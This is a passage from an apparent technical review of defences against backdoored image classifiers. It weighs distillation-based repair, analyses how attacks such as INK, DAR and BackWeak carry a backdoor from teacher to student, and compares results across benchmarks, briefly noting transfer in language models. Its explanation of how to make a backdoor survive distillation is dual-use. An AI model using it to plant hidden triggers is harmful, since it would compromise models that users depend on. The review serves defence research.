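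Suppose the attacker has put a trigger on a picture of a dog and labelled it "truck". The standard model's scores are 8 for "truck", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", so "truck" gets a probability of 0.99. If "truck" is left out, "dog" gets 0.88 and "cat" gets 0.12, so the corrected model learns mainly that the picture shows a dog.

The second step reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 only from 94.4% to 78.3%, so most of the repair happens in the third step. In that step, both models have to learn from each other. When the corrected model learned from an unchanging standard model, attack success stayed high, and when the roles were reversed, accuracy fell.

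The table gives average results, in per cent, with 5% clean data. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10, divided into 100 classes.

| Dataset | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Triggered images classified correctly afterwards | Worst attack, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4 → 3.3 | 91.1 → 88.0 | 74.3 | Narcissus, 86.5 → 9.0 |
| GTSRB | 77.8 → 3.8 | 97.0 → 96.6 | 82.9 | Refool, 64.8 → 8.9 |
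| CIFAR-100 | 83.9 → 3.9 | 71.6 → 66.3 | 52.8 | Label-consistent, 84.4 → 9.7 |

On CIFAR-10, NT-ML reduced Refool's success rate to 3.6%, but the model correctly classified only 43.7% of the images with added reflections, possibly because the reflections make the objects hard to recognise.

Huo and Wolter also tested NAD, which sometimes failed. It left the label-consistent attack with a success rate of 44.9% on CIFAR-10 and BPP with 63.9% on GTSRB. On CIFAR-100, NAD had a slightly lower average attack success rate than NT-ML (3.3%), but its clean accuracy was only 60.8%.

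NT-ML takes more computation than the repair methods, because the defender trains a second model on the full dataset. Each pass takes about twice as long as a pass of ordinary training, but the second model takes only a third as many passes to train, so this step adds roughly 70% to the training time.

### Learning from several suspect models

In *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025) go back to training a new student, but with seven suspect teachers instead of one. They average the teachers' scores for each trusted image and train an intermediate model on the averages and the true labels. They then use the same images to distil that model into a smaller student.

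In the tests, all seven teachers had backdoors with the same target label, but each had its own patch or overlay. On MNIST, the final student had an average attack success rate of 0.1% and a clean accuracy of 98.9%.

The CIFAR-10 results were much weaker. The teachers averaged about 91% attack success and 76% clean accuracy. With 4,000 trusted images, the intermediate model had 2.6% attack success and 68.6% clean accuracy, and the final student had 5.4% and 66.8%. Heydari and colleagues give the 2.6% as their headline figure, although they recommend deploying the final student. They report post-defence results only as averages over the seven triggers, so it isn't clear which trigger was hardest to remove.

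A majority vote among the seven teachers had higher clean accuracy than the student, at 83.1%, and about the same attack success rate, at 5.1%. Because each teacher had a different trigger, a trigger that fooled one often failed to fool most of the others. The vote requires running seven large networks, with about 57 million weights in total, on every image, whereas the student has 2.8 million weights. Distillation is therefore mainly useful here for producing a small model.

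It is also unclear how much the teachers helped, because Heydari and colleagues don't report a network trained on the 4,000 trusted images without a teacher. Xia and colleagues trained several networks from scratch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and got accuracies of 62% to 69%. The distilled student's 66.8% falls within that range, although the architectures and training settings differ. A defender should first compare the student with a network trained on the trusted data alone, because if the student is no better, it gained nothing from the suspect teacher.

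### When trusted images are few

Xia and colleagues varied the number of trusted CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over their six attacks. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy, in per cent. Before the defences, attack success averaged 87.5% and clean accuracy averaged 81.7%.

| Share of training images | Fine-tuning alone | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 images) | 7.8 / 76.0 | 6.4 / 64.1 | 3.6 / 76.6 |
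| 5% (2,500) | 6.3 / 79.3 | 5.7 / 79.0 | 2.4 / 80.4 |
| 10% (5,000) | 6.7 / 80.8 | 5.2 / 80.7 | 3.0 / 81.2 |
| 20% (10,000) | 4.4 / 82.2 | 3.9 / 82.3 | 2.6 / 82.5 |

With 20% of the images, all three methods slightly improved clean accuracy. With 1%, or 500 images, clean accuracy fell by about 5 points with ARGD and almost 18 with NAD. A network that trains repeatedly on so few images can fit their quirks and forget some of what it learned from the other 49,500.

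The NAD paper gives a very different result for 1%. Clean accuracy fell by only 4.7 points, but attack success stayed at 35.9%, compared with 6.4% in the table. The setting of β could explain the difference, since a high value removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy more. If so, a defender who uses NAD with 500 images may have to choose between an inaccurate model and one that is still unsafe.

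The number of classes also matters. In Huo and Wolter's tests, NAD lost nearly 11 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, where 5% of the training data is only 25 images per class. It lost about 4 points on CIFAR-10, where 5% is 250 images per class.

Liu and colleagues argue that NAD and ARGD lose too much accuracy because they are designed for small trusted datasets, and that a defender with more trusted data can distil the suspect model into a new student instead. The results above support the claim about accuracy for very small datasets, but with a 5% trusted dataset ARGD lost only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. A new student has to learn everything from the trusted images and the teacher's outputs on them, whereas a repaired model keeps most of what it learned from the original data. Neither the NAD nor the ARGD experiments include a new student distilled from the suspect model, so they don't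 show how many trusted images it would need to match a repaired one.

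## When does a backdoor pass from teacher to student?

A backdoor passes to the student if it affects the teacher's outputs on the images the defender uses for distillation. A yellow square doesn't appear in trusted photographs, so the student never learns the teacher's response to it. In tests, students inherited INK's contrast backdoor almost intact, because some trusted photographs have high contrast. An attacker can also make a backdoor pass to the student when none of the distillation images contain the trigger, by training the teacher so that the backdoor slightly shifts its outputs on ordinary images.

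### The support condition

The student's training loss is an average over the distillation images, so the teacher's predictions on other images don't affect it. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* concludes that a backdoor transfers only if some of the distillation images carry its trigger.

Suppose a defender distils a ten-class model on 10,000 trusted images. If the trigger is a BadNets patch, none of the images carries it, so the teacher behaves normally on all of them. If the trigger is an image variance in the top 1%, about 100 images carry it, and about 90 of those belong to classes other than the target, "airplane". The teacher labels these 90 "airplane" too, and the student trains on the wrong labels in every pass through the data.

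The paper tested this on ImageNet, using only clean images for distillation. It compared DAR with four attacks that use artificial triggers. DAR relabels training images that share a common corner patch (the spatial version) or similar low-frequency content (the frequency version). The table gives attack success rates in per cent for two pairs of models. The smaller student is a ResNet-18 with half the usual number of channels.

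| Attack | ResNet-50 teacher | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-18 teacher | Half-width student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.1 | 0.1 | 99.0 | 0.1 |
| Blended | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.6 | 0.1 |
| Refool | 97.7 | 0.8 | 96.4 | 1.0 |
| WaNet | 100.0 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 0.6 |
| DAR, spatial | 99.9 | 96.2 | 99.9 | 94.8 |
| DAR, frequency | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 99.0 |

A model guessing at random among 1,000 classes would choose the target label 0.1% of the time, so BadNets and Blended disappeared completely. Students of DAR's teachers were 0.4 to 2.5 points less accurate on clean images than students of a clean teacher. DAR also transferred from the ResNet-50 teacher to two students with quite different designs, with success rates of 84.6% to 96.2%.

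Channel activity in the teachers supports this explanation, though unevenly. For each attack, the researchers found the four channels that contributed most to the target label on triggered images, then ranked their activity on 20,000 clean images against that of ordinary channels. WaNet's channels were at the 0.6th percentile and Blended's at the 21st, so clean images barely activated them. The spatial version of DAR was at the 79th percentile, but the frequency version was only at the 28th. With the top eight channels, the frequency version differs more clearly from the artificial triggers, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 22nd or lower.

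*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models. Most earlier backdoors did not pass to the student, and the paper hypothesises that this is because their triggers rarely occur in distillation data.

### Why correct labels may not stop it

Trusted images come with correct labels, which contradict the teacher whenever a natural trigger activates the backdoor. The outcome depends on the mixing weight α, which sets how much the teacher counts in the distillation loss. At a temperature of 1, the loss for an image is lowest when the student gives each class the probability

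(1 − α) × y + α × p

where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and p is the teacher's probability.

Suppose the teacher gives a high-contrast truck a probability of 0.99 for "airplane" and 0.01 for "truck". With α at 0.7, the student should learn 0.69 for "airplane" and 0.31 for "truck", so it copies the mistake. With α at 0.3, the values are 0.30 and 0.70, so it predicts the true label. The two labels tie when α is about 0.5. At a temperature of 4, the same two-class calculation gives a tie at about 0.33, so softening the probabilities gives the teacher more influence.

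The DAR experiments used a temperature of 4 and an α of 0.7. Lowering α to 0.5 reduced the spatial version's success in the half-width student from 94.8% to 52.5%, but the frequency version still reached 94.8%. Clean accuracy rose by more than one percentage point in both cases, so a defender loses little by trying a lower α first.

The paper suggests that the frequency version persists because images with the chosen low-frequency pattern are concentrated in certain classes. This makes the pattern partly a useful feature for recognising those classes, so learning it helps the student classify images correctly.

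### INK's results in four settings

Liu and colleagues distilled ResNet-18 teachers backdoored with INK in four settings. In the first, the student had the same design and dataset as the teacher. In the others, it had a different design (GoogLeNet), a different dataset or a slightly different task. The different dataset was CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 pictures with ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The different task was "CIFAR-9", presumably CIFAR-10 without one of its classes. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for INK, WaNet, LIRA, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus.

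| Dataset and attack | Teacher | Same design and data | Different design | Different dataset | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, INK-I | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, INK-L | 98.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 98.8 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10, highest of the others | 99.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| GTSRB, INK-I | 96.2 | 85.3 | 100 | – | 99.9 |
| GTSRB, INK-L | 98.5 | 96.0 | 95.2 | – | 94.4 |
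| GTSRB, highest of the others | 99.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | – | 1.7 |

The original table labels the INK rows "RSBA-CI" and "RSBA-CL". These are almost certainly earlier names for INK-I and INK-L, because all four teacher figures match those given for INK elsewhere in the paper, and the text discusses the rows as INK's results.

The success rate of over 98% after distillation given in the paper's abstract holds for INK-I on CIFAR-10 but not for the whole table. INK-I averages 97.5% over its seven results and INK-L averages 95.8%. The lowest figure, 85.3%, comes from the setting where the student most resembled the teacher. Each setting has only one figure, so it's hard to tell whether this reflects a real weakness or an unlucky training run.

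None of this changes the main finding, because every INK result is far above every result for the other attacks. But Liu and colleagues don't give the students' clean accuracy, the mixing weight or the temperature, so a defender can't tell whether a lower α would have weakened INK as it weakened the spatial version of DAR.

### Does every dataset contain the trigger?

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that INK should survive distillation on other datasets, because image variance has nearly the same distribution in all of them. The proof treats every pixel value in every colour channel as an independent draw from the same normal distribution, with variance σ². Averaging three channels then gives grey values with a variance of σ²/3. For an image with n pixels, INK's measure V, which is 100 times the grey-level variance, follows

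V ~ 100σ² / (3(n − 1)) × χ²(n − 1)

where χ²(n − 1) is the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared, independent standard normal values. Standardising the training set makes σ equal to 1, which leaves only the image size in the formula. Two datasets with images of the same size should therefore have the same distribution of V.

The formula is correct for such images, but it describes random noise rather than photographs. A χ²(n − 1) variable has a mean of n − 1 and a standard deviation of √(2(n − 1)). For a CIFAR-10 image, with 1,024 pixels, V would have a mean of 33.3 and a relative spread of

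√(2/1,023) = 0.044

or about 4%. Nearly all images would have a V between 29 and 38.

INK-L's threshold is 160, about 86 standard deviations above that mean. If the proof described real images, no CIFAR-10 photograph would carry the trigger, so the backdoor would have no support. INK-L also includes a step that lowers the variance of images from other classes when it exceeds the threshold, and this step would never be used.

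Real photographs vary far more in contrast because neighbouring pixels are similar. A 200-pixel patch of sky may provide little more information about the image's contrast than a single pixel. If an image behaved like 20 independent values instead of 1,024, the relative spread would be √(2/19), or about 32%. The colour channels also tend to rise and fall together, which makes the average grey-level variance higher than the proof predicts.

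Standardisation doesn't solve the problem, because it fixes the variance of the whole dataset but still lets variance differ between images. Suppose half the images in one dataset have a variance of 0.5 and half have 1.5, while every image in another has a variance of 1. If all the images have the same average brightness, both datasets have an overall variance of 1. If the trigger is a variance above 1.4, half the images in the first dataset carry it and none in the second do.

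The support of a natural pattern can change greatly from one set of images to another. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* counted the images in ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial damage such as fog and snow, that met DAR's rules. Across the whole dataset, the spatial rule covered 6.7% of images and the frequency rule 5.6%, not far from the intended 5% and 3%. But the frequency rule covered 0.2% of the snowy images and 32.4% of the foggy ones.

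The INK experiments don't depend on the proof. They show that CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and GTSRB contain enough high-contrast images for the backdoor to transfer, but the same may not be true of other trusted data, such as photographs taken by one indoor camera under constant light.

### What happens when the distillation data changes

DAR's most informative tests keep the teacher fixed and change only the distillation images. With pictures from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, both versions had a 100% success rate in the student. This is higher than with ImageNet, perhaps because COCO pictures have no ImageNet labels to contradict the teacher. With computer-generated images, the rates were 94.8% for the spatial version and 100% for the frequency version, but those students classified only about 15% of clean images correctly, making them too inaccurate for practical use.

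The next experiment used students distilled on 50-class subsets of ImageNet. When the subset included the target class, the spatial version succeeded 94.7% of the time and the frequency version almost always. When it did not, both rates fell to exactly 0%, while clean accuracy stayed above 88%. The paper's explanation is that removing the target class removes the backdoor's support.

This explanation doesn't follow from the support condition. DAR's rules select images by their corner or low-frequency content, and the paper notes that the images selected by the spatial rule are spread fairly evenly across classes. Removing one class should therefore keep most of the triggered images. The teacher would still give them the target label, so by the paper's account the student should inherit the backdoor.

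A simpler explanation is that the student had no output for the missing class, so it could never predict the target label, which would guarantee a rate of 0%. The paper doesn't say whether the student kept that output. A clearer test would keep the target class and remove only the images that carry the trigger.

Leaving out a class as a defence takes a lot of computation because the defender doesn't know the target label. They would have to train a separate student for each class they leave out, which means 10 students for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Each student would also lose the ability to recognise the class it leaves out. For example, removing the "stop sign" output prevents a trigger from causing that prediction, but the student can then no longer identify real stop signs.

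A less demanding approach uses the trusted labels. The defender could find the trusted images that the teacher misclassifies and train the student on those images using only their true labels. In the ten-class example, this would remove the teacher's influence on all 90 high-contrast images that it wrongly labels "airplane". The defender wouldn't need to know the trigger or the target label.

The drawback is that the student would also lose the teacher's probabilities on images where the teacher makes ordinary mistakes. INK's CIFAR-10 teachers were about 86% accurate, so the student would learn from labels alone on roughly 14% of new images. Some of the backdoor could still pass to the student, because on an image just below the threshold the teacher might give "airplane" an unusually high probability while still predicting the correct class. None of these studies tests this approach, so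 its effect on INK and DAR is unknown.

### Transfer without triggered images

The support condition alone does not explain why, as Wang and Zhao report, artificial triggers can pass from teacher to student. Their attack, BackWeak, uses a faint pattern that has little effect on clean models. They split each dataset in half between the attacker and the victim, so the victim's images never contained the pattern.

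With a ResNet-34 teacher, BackWeak succeeded in 60.8% to 99.9% of cases on students trained on CIFAR-10, and in 69.7% to 98.5% on students trained on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. These ranges cover three student designs and three kinds of distillation, in which the student matched the teacher's probabilities, its internal features or the relations it found between images. The students' accuracy on clean images was usually within three percentage points of the accuracy of students with clean teachers.

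This backdoor differs from an ordinary one mainly in how slowly the attacker adds it to a trained clean model. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, when the student matched the teacher's probabilities.

| Learning rate | Attack success, teacher | Attack success, student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 33.5 |
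| 0.0001 | 99.9 | 97.4 |

The backdoor worked in all three teachers, and the trigger never appeared in the distillation images, so support can't explain why the students differed. Wang and Zhao think large steps create a separate response to the trigger, which leaves the model's behaviour on clean images unchanged. They think small steps mix the backdoor into the features the model uses for everything, which slightly shifts its probabilities on clean images, and the student learns this shift.

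The support condition therefore needs rewording. A student still learns only from the teacher's outputs on the distillation images, but those outputs can carry traces of a backdoor even when the images don't contain the trigger. Excluding triggered images thus doesn't guarantee a safe student.

Wang and Zhao also tried a plain white patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which reached 75.3% to 91.4% success in the students. This result is weaker evidence against the original condition, because photographs with white backgrounds contain areas that look much like the patch.

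BackWeak's backdoor transfers less when the student follows the teacher less closely. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the attack success rate in the student from 97.4% to 18.5% and slightly raised clean accuracy. Lowering the temperature from 5 to 1 cut the success rate to 21.1% and reduced accuracy by 0.7 points. Repairing the teacher with Neural Attention Distillation before distilling it also reduced the students' attack success rate, to between 3.2% and 9.8%. This is about the same as in students of clean teachers, but the students' clean accuracy fell by 2.6 to 5.4 points.

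### Backdoor or adversarial perturbation?

ADBA, by Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021), and SCAR (2025) reported transfer with an artificial trigger before BackWeak did. Both attacks optimise the trigger itself and use a practice student to simulate the victim's distillation. Wang and Zhao argue that much of these attacks' success does not come from a backdoor, because the optimised triggers can fool models that nobody has tampered with.

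The evidence against ADBA is strong on CIFAR-10. Clean students assigned the target label to between 85.4% and 97.0% of images with ADBA's trigger added. Students of ADBA's backdoored teacher did so for 89.8% to 96.8%. The backdoor therefore added little to the effect of the trigger alone.

On ImageNet, by contrast, the trigger had almost no effect on clean models, but adding the backdoor reduced the teacher's clean accuracy from 74.1% to 27.3%. One student had an attack success rate of 96.0% but a clean accuracy of only 13.9%. The trigger raised the share of images given the target label by only 8.6 percentage points, so this student was already giving most images that label without it.

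Wang and Zhao also weakened ADBA's trigger until it no longer affected a clean model, and attack success in the students fell to between 6.7% and 19.0%. They take this as proof that ADBA depends on an adversarial perturbation. But the teacher's attack success rate had also fallen, to 8.1%, so there was hardly any backdoor left to transfer. The ADBA results come from Wang and Zhao's reimplementation, because the original code isn't public.

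SCAR aims for a teacher that is unaffected by the trigger and a student that gives triggered images the target label, so that a defender who tests the teacher finds no backdoor. Wang and Zhao tested a simplified version, which finds a trigger that fools clean models, then trains the teacher to resist it. When the trigger could change pixels by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, it succeeded 1.5% of the time on the teacher and 84.2% to 88.1% on the students. On a clean teacher, the same trigger increased the share of images given the target label by 89.8 percentage points.

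The support condition explains this result. The teacher's resistance to the trigger appears only on triggered images, so the student never learns it and is as easy to fool as any ordinary model. However, the simplified version leaves out the practice student that SCAR uses when training the teacher, so the test can't show that the full attack adds nothing.

This dispute affects which defence to choose. If the trigger works only on students of one teacher, the defender can repair or replace that teacher. If it also works on clean models, replacing the teacher won't help, and the defender needs protection against adversarial perturbations instead.

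The INK and DAR experiments, which use natural triggers, also don't report how often the edited images fool a clean model. This is less worrying for DAR, which was tested with three target classes on a 100-class version of ImageNet. In the student, the frequency version succeeded about 97% of the time for every target, and the spatial version succeeded 79% to 86% of the time. An edit that naturally made images look like one class would be unlikely to work equally well for three. INK's contrast stretch also seems unlikely to make a clean model assign 99% of images to one chosen class, but this would be easy to check.

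### A clean teacher with poisoned images

An attacker who can't tamper with the teacher may still be able to tamper with the distillation data. Ma, Mitra and colleagues did this in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, using a clean teacher and a small white patch as the trigger.

Ordinary poisoning works poorly against a student that learns from a clean teacher. If the attacker adds a patch to an image of a deer and labels it "frog", the teacher still predicts "deer". In CIFAR-10 tests, this attack succeeded almost every time when the student learned only from labels, and almost never when it learned only from the teacher.

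Ma and colleagues instead made small adversarial changes to images of deer so that the clean teacher predicted "frog". They then added the patch and labelled the images "frog". Both the label and the teacher's prediction were now wrong, so the student had no correct signal to learn from. With a standard method of making these changes, the student classified 99% of deer images that had the patch but no adversarial changes as frogs, whether or not it also learned from labels. For a student trained on clean data, the rate was 3% to 4%.

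The attack's success depended on the student learning the patch instead of the adversarial changes, because the test images had only the patch. When another well-known method was used to make the adversarial changes, the success rate was 6% to 13%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attackers used generated pictures that blended a Chihuahua into an Egyptian cat. The attack succeeded 90% to 98% of the time, but students trained on clean data also had success rates of 7% to 39%.

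According to the paper's abstract, the attack remains effective at a 10% poisoning rate. The rate refers to the deer images, so 500 images were poisoned, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The attack's success rate at that level was about 75%.

This attack relies on untrusted data, so it doesn't defeat distillation on trusted data. It does show that checking labels with a reliable teacher isn't enough to establish that the data can be trusted, because the teacher predicts the same false labels. A person checking them would notice a deer labelled "frog". Ma and colleagues suggest rejecting images whose predicted label changes under small transformations, or looking for groups of similar images that the teacher assigns to an unrelated class, but they tested neither.

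### What each attacker must control

The table compares the access each attack needs. The success rates, in per cent, come from different datasets and models, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the distillation images must contain | Attack success in students |
|---|---|---|---|
| INK-I | Labels of about 1% of the teacher's training images | Some high-contrast images | 85.3–100 |
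| INK-L | Pixels of some of the teacher's training images | Some high-contrast images | 94.3–98.8 |
| DAR | Labels of 3% or 5% of the teacher's training images | Some images with the chosen pattern | 94.8–99.0 |
| BackWeak | All of the teacher's training | Ordinary images similar to the attacker's | 60.8–99.9 |
| ADBA and SCAR | All of the teacher's training, plus practice students | Ordinary images | Disputed |
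| Attack by Ma and colleagues | Images and labels added to the distillation data, plus access to the clean teacher | The attacker's own images | Up to 100 |

INK needs the least access, since someone who supplies part of a training set could carry it out without seeing the teacher or the trusted data. DAR's poisoning also changes only labels, but the paper assumes the attacker controls all of the teacher's training. BackWeak, ADBA and SCAR suit someone who publishes finished models for others to download.

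Before distilling, a defender can ask who supplied the trusted images. They can also repair a downloaded teacher, which stopped BackWeak. They can't easily confirm that the trusted images lack a natural trigger, because they would have to know which property to look for.

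## How do the three families compare under the same tests?

No family of defences does well in every independent test. Trigger search finds small patches fairly reliably. Repair by distillation works on small images but can ruin an ImageNet model. Simple input transformations often leave the trigger working. Researchers have tried only a few defences from each family against natural-statistic triggers, and most of those defences failed.

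### Results on small and large datasets

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses one adversarial perturbation as the trigger on every image. They kept each defence's default settings because defence papers rarely explain how to choose them when the attack is unknown.

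Their experiments include SCALE-UP (a transformation-based detector), NAD (repair by distillation) and two trigger-search methods, Neural Cleanse and UNICORN. The table shows results for SCALE-UP and NAD, averaged over attacks and networks. Each column is for a different share of poisoned training images, and each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Dataset and defence | No attack | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
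|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SCALE-UP | 62.4 / 0.6 | 62.2 / 48.6 | 63.2 / 62.4 | 61.2 / 78.0 | 55.5 / 84.3 |
| CIFAR-100, NAD | 68.3 / 0.6 | 65.1 / 32.0 | 64.5 / 33.2 | 61.8 / 20.5 | 62.1 / 25.0 |
| ImageNet, SCALE-UP | 20.2 / 33.4 | 17.1 / 78.9 | 19.6 / 84.7 | 19.0 / 87.1 | 19.0 / 99.7 |
| ImageNet, NAD | 0.1 / 50.0 | 0.1 / 42.9 | 0.1 / 50.0 | 0.1 / 50.0 | 0.1 / 50.0 |

The four networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with no attack and no defence. NAD therefore lowered a clean model's accuracy by about 12 points, and SCALE-UP lowered it by more than 17, presumably because it rejected many clean images. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 74% of the time on average, so SCALE-UP seems to have blocked few triggered images at the two highest poisoning rates. Guo and colleagues' better results for SCALE-UP were AUROCs, which don't depend on a single cut-off, whereas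 here the method used its default cut-off.

NAD was one of the two best defences on CIFAR-100. It cut the success rate of simple patch and overlay attacks to 1% or less, so most of its remaining failures must come from harder attacks such as Narcissus. On ImageNet, it left models with an accuracy of 0.1%, no better than guessing. A model that gives the same answer to every picture has an attack success rate of 100% if that answer is the target label and 0% otherwise. This may explain why the average attack success rate there is close to 50% even without an attack.

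A low attack success rate can also mean that the attack was weak to begin with. WaNet succeeded only 43% of the time on undefended CIFAR-100 models, compared with over 95% in most studies that propose defences.

Meta-Sift, which picks out a clean part of the training data before training starts, was the only method that protected ImageNet models without ruining their accuracy. It kept accuracy at about 71% and attack success at no more than 1.4%, but on CIFAR-100 it left accuracy at only about 12%. It also can't help someone who receives only a finished model, because it needs the original training data.

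Abad and colleagues tested the two searches separately, on ten poisoned models for each setting. The searches generally found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed successful Narcissus ones. They worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. Because these models were all poisoned, the results don't show how often the searches would wrongly flag a clean model.

### Gaps in the published evidence

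Results can vary even when nothing in the set-up changes. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times on CIFAR-100, and the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. Many papers report a single run, so a difference of a few points between two methods may be due to chance.

Small datasets also make the defences look better than they are, as the results for NAD show, and most papers use CIFAR-10 or MNIST. Only about 5% of the papers in the review report how long the defence takes, yet three of the defences that Abad and colleagues ran did not finish within ten hours. Fewer than half of the papers report clean accuracy, which is needed because a defence can always reduce attack success by ruining the model.

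About 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows about the defence, but according to the review's introduction, researchers almost never test such attackers. The 58% is probably the better guide because it comes from a paper-by-paper count, though a paper can consider an informed attacker without testing a strong one.

In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) ran 122,236 experiments to test 16 model-repair methods against eight attacks. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones, so a defender has little reason to prefer a repair method just because it is recent.

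*BackdoorBench* (2024) covers 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, across four datasets, four networks and five poisoning ratios. It was set up because earlier comparisons used different settings, which made them unfair or misleading. Later studies have adopted its software and rules, which makes their results easier to compare.

### Transformation and search against the same attacks

The most direct comparison of transformation and search is in *TROJANZOO* (2020), in which Pang, Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of defence on the same backdoored models, ten for each attack. The table includes two transformations, one that shrinks the image and enlarges it again and one that rebuilds it with an autoencoder. For these, it gives the fall in attack success in percentage points, from a starting rate of at least 93%. For STRIP, it gives the share of triggered images detected when the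 cut-off rejects 5% of clean ones. For Neural Cleanse, it gives the anomaly index, where a value above 2 indicates a backdoor.

| Attack | Shrink and enlarge | Autoencoder | STRIP | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7% | 3.08 |
| Trojan Attack | 0.4 | 37.4 | 13% | 2.69 |
| Reflection (Refool) | 5.4 | 78.6 | 34% | 2.48 |
| Trigger at random positions | 67.8 | 11.0 | 27% | 2.44 |
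| Latent Backdoor | 4.1 | 42.6 | 91% | 2.12 |
| Added module | 89.9 | 87.8 | 10% | 0.04 |
| ABE | 0.5 | 4.6 | 7% | 2.67 |
| IMC | 0.2 | 16.0 | 99% | 1.66 |

Latent Backdoor ties the trigger to the target class's internal features, so the backdoor survives fine-tuning. The "added module" attack leaves the network unchanged and attaches a separate part that detects the trigger. ABE trains the network to represent triggered and clean images similarly, and IMC optimises the trigger and the model together.

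Neural Cleanse flagged six of the eight attacks, and no other defence in the table handled as many. It missed the added-module attack, which leaves the original network intact, and IMC, which changes the model as little as possible.

Shrinking images and then enlarging them had almost no effect on BadNets, because enlarging puts the trigger patch back where it was. ShrinkPad does much better because it moves the patch. The autoencoder removed more triggers but reduced clean accuracy by about 11 points, compared with 4 for shrinking and enlarging.

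When Pang and colleagues ran STRIP against BadNets, it detected only 7% of triggered images, barely more than the 5% of clean images it rejected. In Gao and colleagues' earlier tests, it had detected every triggered image. A small patch may dominate STRIP's mixtures in one model but not in another, depending on how strongly the model has learned it.

The defences also differ in running time. STRIP took 0.18 seconds per image, while Neural Cleanse took about 1,800 seconds per model, so STRIP takes less total time until the model has classified about 10,000 images. The autoencoder took 24 seconds per image, which would rule it out for most live uses. All these times are from 2020 hardware, but Neural Cleanse still needs to run only once per model, while the other two must run on every image.

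Neither Pang and colleagues nor Abad and colleagues tested a diffusion-based purifier, a form of input transformation. Most of the evidence for these purifiers still comes from researchers who were proposing their own.

### When the trusted images come from somewhere else

Most tests of repair methods use clean images from the same source as the training data, but a defender may have only photographs from another camera or pictures from a generative model. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of trusted images, keeping the number of images at 5% of the training set.

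The table shows repair after a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that moves the weights further from their starting point. ANP prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights. SAU is related to trigger search because it looks for small changes to images that could mimic a trigger and trains the model to ignore them.

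| Trusted images | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | ANP | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source, held back from training | 88.7 / 1.9 | 90.2 / 1.2 | 89.0 / 1.3 | 86.8 / 0.7 |
| Same source, brightness changed | 88.2 / 1.6 | 89.7 / 1.6 | 86.9 / 0.3 | 87.6 / 1.7 |
| Synthetic | 86.2 / 3.2 | 87.8 / 0.8 | 88.4 / 0.5 | 88.5 / 0.4 |
| Selected from ImageNet | 76.4 / 1.7 | 79.7 / 0.8 | 82.7 / 0.0 | 79.9 / 0.8 |

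Every method still removed the backdoor when given unfamiliar images, so such images mainly harm accuracy. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 12 points lower with ImageNet images than with held-back images, and accuracy after ANP was 6 points lower. Wei and colleagues found that methods that change many weights, among which they count NAD, generally lose more accuracy than methods that change few.

Clean accuracy can fall much further when there are more classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, FT-SAM with synthetic images reduced the success rate of BadNets to almost zero but left clean accuracy at 15.4%. The same setup kept clean accuracy at 90.1% on GTSRB.

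Wei and colleagues also tried clean images that the suspect model had already trained on. These preserved accuracy best, but fine-tuning on them removed less of the Blended backdoor than fine-tuning on new images did, because a model changes little when fine-tuned on images it already handles well.

Wei and colleagues propose Guided Input Calibration (GIC) to reduce the loss of accuracy. Before the repair, GIC slightly changes each trusted image so that the suspect model classifies it correctly with more confidence. For fine-tuning with ImageNet pictures, GIC raised clean accuracy from 76.4% to 85.1% and slightly lowered attack success, to 1.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy from 15.4% to 39.6%.

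GIC could backfire against a natural-statistic trigger. Suppose a trusted photograph of a truck has high contrast and the suspect model classifies it as "airplane". Repair should benefit from this photograph, because its correct label contradicts the backdoor. But GIC would change the image until the model classifies it as a truck, and the easiest way may be to lower its contrast. The repair would then lose one of its few useful examples. Wei and colleagues didn't test a natural-statistic trigger, so this is a prediction.

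Their study also doesn't cover very small sets of trusted images. The best evidence for those is still Xia and colleagues' test with 500 CIFAR-10 images.

### The families side by side

The next table combines these evaluations with the results in earlier sections. The ranges come from different models and datasets, so they are only a rough guide.

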